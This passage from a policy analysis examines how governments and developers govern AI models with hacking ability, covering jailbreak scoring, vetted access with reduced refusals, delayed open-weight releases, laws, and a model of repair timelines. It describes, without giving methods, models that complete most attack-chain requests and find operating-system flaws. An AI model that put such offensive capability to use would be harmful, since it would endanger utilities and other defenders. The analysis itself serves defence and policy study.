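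Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge jailbreaks. Their draft would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would have scored low on added ability. An agreed scale might have let officials ask for a fix without shutting down the service.

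### A voluntary review for closed models

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order based on cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The section on releases states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

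Much of the order concerned defence. It created a clearinghouse for government and industry to find flaws and coordinate repairs. It also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These measures remain useful after an ability has spread because defenders still have flaws to repair.

The framework that followed in August covers only closed models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release. Hoefer, who works for the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might extend the framework to open-weight models. That could bring in American developers who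 publish weights, but Moonshot has little reason to volunteer.

On 29 September six American companies signed a further agreement at the White House, promising internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Audits may improve how these companies run their closed services, but they give nobody control over a copy that a foreign company has published.

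### Access for vetted users

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security workers models that refuse less. It has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes filters around the ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with different training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests on advanced requests, such as building a chain of attacks or getting past a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them without Daybreak and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

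The filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model's own training still led it to refuse. Blue is meant for more routine work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs. OpenAI used the Cyber version to find over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker greater control of a computer. Such a model is very useful to defenders, but it would also be very useful to a criminal who gained access to it.

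OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires individual users to have hardware security keys. For the newer GPT-6 Cyber, it also restricts API access to approved internet addresses, which makes a stolen password or key less useful. OpenAI can close the account of an approved customer who misbehaves. A developer that shared the weights with trusted partners would instead depend on every partner keeping them safe.

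Restricting access this way excludes many legitimate defenders. By late November, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only with Red approval, which individuals could not apply for. A freelance researcher who finds flaws in hospital equipment might be refused the help that a large company gets. Approved organisations may not resell access or build it into services for their own customers, and paying for a contract does not guarantee approval.

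OpenAI already allows Blue users fuller help from some older models than from its newest ones. This is sensible because once an equally capable model is available to download, withholding the older closed model from a freelance defender protects very little. The developer can then relax the rules for the older model's abilities and keep the strictest checks for abilities that open-weight models still lack.

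### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026, though no American rule required it to. The company had trained the model to find security flaws, but it writes in *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

The delay applied only to the weights of the full model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* shows that Z.ai sold access to the hosted model in the meantime, at $4.40 per million output tokens. Z.ai also published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash before those of the full model, and Flash later built the $20.40 attack in Anthropic's test. A staged release that covers only the largest model can miss a smaller one with enough of the same ability to be misused.

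Still, Z.ai's decision is evidence that a Chinese developer will sometimes delay a release over concerns about misuse. In November it went further, in a framework written with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI (Tse et al.). The framework recommends stricter limits for open releases than for closed ones, because filters can reduce some of the risk only while a model stays closed. This recommendation is guidance, so competitors can ignore it. An agreement among the few companies able to publish such models would be worth more than another promise from companies that keep theirs closed.

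China may also restrict the spread of its models by law. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open weights. Such restrictions could slow the spread of Chinese models more than any American rule could, at least until another country's developers caught up. But according to the Stanford researcher Graham Webster in The Next Web, China's existing rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic cyber or biological misuse.

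### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs accept that these models are cheap, effective and easy to customise, but call dependence on them a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

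Those precautions are reasonable if the worry is that a model contains hidden flaws or gives a foreign government leverage. They would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because a ransomware gang does not bid for federal contracts and can download the same file that DoorDash has to delete. Anthropic made much the same point in July, when Dario Amodei argued against banning American businesses from using Chinese weights.

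A broader ban would also be expensive. Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. Stronger American open-weight models would give companies an alternative, but criminals could download those too. The proposal could therefore increase the supply of capable models to criminals unless the American developers tested them well.

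### What binding law requires

Several governments now place legal duties on frontier developers. Most of these duties cover testing and disclosure and do not control who may have a model.

| Law | Main duties | Downloadable models | Small modifiers | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation for general-purpose models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for those with systemic risk | Excuses free, open-source releases from some documentation, unless they carry systemic risk | Mostly exempt | Covered if they supply the EU market |
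| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Same as closed models | Exempt | Hard to enforce without a local business |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Same as closed models | Exempt; the duties start above $500 million in annual revenue | Hard to enforce without a local business |

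The EU presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's law starts at 10²⁶. The earlier rough estimate for Kimi K3 is 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both. That estimate leaves out post-training and assumes an illustrative amount of data, so K3 may be over the EU threshold. But efficient training can produce a model close to the frontier that stays under a fixed threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model anyway, so more efficient training is less likely to put a model outside the EU rule.

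The Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model. For a closed service, this would work much as the American order did. For published weights, it could end official downloads in Europe while leaving every existing copy running. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the EU's voluntary code for developers emphasises pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users because misuse is so hard to monitor after an open release.

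Incident reporting has a similar gap. A company that runs its own model can learn of an attack from its logs and report it within 72 hours. The developer of a downloaded model has no such logs and may learn of the attack from news reports. These laws therefore produce the most information about closed models, which are already the easiest to monitor.

New York's revenue threshold exempts universities and startups from paperwork they could hardly afford. It also exempts a well-funded startup that earns little, even if it publishes a very capable model. Revenue is a fair measure of who can pay for compliance, but not of how dangerous a model is. A law could keep the exemption for most duties but still require a basic misuse test from anyone publishing weights near the frontier, perhaps run free of charge by a government laboratory. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028,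 but only of large developers.

Three major proposals in Congress go further: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If downloadable models trail closed ones by six months, they would by then match the closed models that existed a year after the law passed.

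Requiring approval before release could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, which no current American law clearly does, but it could not stop a company in Beijing from uploading them to a server in China. Congress could forbid American sites to host the weights and American cloud providers to run them. This would probably deter companies and casual users, but not determined criminals.

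### A capability that spreads in six months

Suppose that on 1 January an American developer finds that its new closed model can break into a control device used by 4,000 water utilities. On 1 July a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that can do the same. The table shows what each kind of rule achieves before and after 1 July.

| Rule | January to June | From July |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | May already have delayed the foreign model | Can delay its successor, but a gang can run this one |
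| Testing before release | Finds the ability and warns the utilities | Measures the foreign model but cannot withdraw it |
| Approval before publication | Stops American companies from publishing the ability | Mostly keeps American copies off a market that has foreign ones |
| Export order on the closed model | Keeps out foreign attackers and foreign utilities alike | Keeps foreign utilities from a model that could help them |
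| Vetted access | Helps security workers repair devices before most attackers can exploit them | Still helps, particularly if the closed model has improved |
| Filters and account bans | Stop most attackers, but some find a jailbreak | Restrict only that developer's customers |
| Rules for hosts and clouds | Have no file to act on yet | Slow casual users and make large-scale attacks harder |
| Ban on business use of foreign weights | Has nothing to ban yet | Burdens companies and leaves attackers alone |

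How much the six months are worth depends on the repairs. Suppose the utilities can replace *r* devices a month, and *U* of them are still unprotected when the weights appear. The number then falls steadily to zero over *U*/*r* months, so the total exposure, counted in utility-months, is

exposure = *U*² / (2*r*).

| What happens | *r* | *U* when the weights appear | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody starts repairs until the weights appear | 200 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
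| The developer keeps the danger secret for two months | 200 | 3,200 | 25,600 |
| Repairs start on 1 January | 200 | 2,800 | 19,600 |
| Repairs start on 1 January, and the open release comes two months later | 200 | 2,400 | 14,400 |
| Repairs start on 1 January, and vetted access speeds them up by half | 300 | 2,200 | about 8,100 |

If nobody repairs anything before July, the exposure will be 40,000 utility-months even if every restriction works perfectly for six months. The exposure would have been the same if the weights had come out in January and repairs had started that day, so the restrictions would only have delayed the danger until later in the year.

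Speeding up repairs by half reduces exposure more than delaying the open release by two months. Governments would have to delay the foreign release by about five extra months to get the same result without faster repairs. The numbers are invented, and real attackers would look for the weakest utilities first. The model also excludes misuse of the closed service before July. But exposure depends on the square of the number of utilities left unprotected, so early repairs reduce it substantially.

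The result favours preparing for the spread and using restricted access to gain time for it. Supporters of pre-release control are right to value keeping the ability closed from January to June, since the utilities would otherwise start too late. From July, supporters of open release have the better argument about this ability, because continued restrictions at home would mostly burden defenders and honest businesses while criminals used the foreign copy.

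This would change if repairs were nearly impossible, for example if the utilities could replace only ten devices a month, or if the danger were a virus for which no vaccine existed. Preparation would then remove little of the exposure during any realistic delay. Keeping the ability closed would protect almost the whole population, but only for as long as it stayed closed. The case for pre-release control would be much stronger, but that control would need foreign developers to take part. Just Security accepts that export controls can gain time, but doubts that they can determine who leads in AI when models and methods spread worldwide.

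### Who decides on access

These access rules give a few companies and officials a great deal of power. When only trusted partners may use the best model, somebody has to choose them, and they gain an advantage over competitors. The US government said it would not publish its review framework, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners was public. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A small developer cannot plan for a standard it cannot read, and a company left off the list cannot tell whether officials judged it unsafe or overlooked it.

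The danger goes beyond business, since a government that controls access to the strongest hacking models can use them itself while denying them to the journalists, opposition groups and foreign states it might spy on. Tse and colleagues list spreading power among the main benefits of open weights, because more people can then study, adapt and help govern AI.

One answer to this objection is that open weights spread power less than they seem to. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies. Amodei adds that an authoritarian government could keep its most dangerous model secret while everyone else published theirs. These points weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a newspaper with one copy of a capable model can still check its own systems without asking permission, even if a spy agency has thousands of copies.

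Supporters of restricted access can also reply that the rules need to cover only a few abilities, so most models could still spread freely. This is convincing only if the limits stay narrow. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no public standard to meet. Its order switched off two general-purpose models over a hacking concern, so Fable's users also lost its help with law, medicine and ordinary programming.

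Anthropic has called for a "durable, transparent process" that applies equally to all frontier developers. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing the details of a hacking test could help developers train for it or give attackers ideas. There is less reason to keep secret which kinds of ability trigger a restriction, how long it can last and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

A restriction could also expire automatically when independent testers find the same ability in a downloadable model, unless officials show that the restriction still protects someone. Without such a limit, rules introduced to protect water utilities for six months could let a few companies decide for years which firms can compete with their customers.
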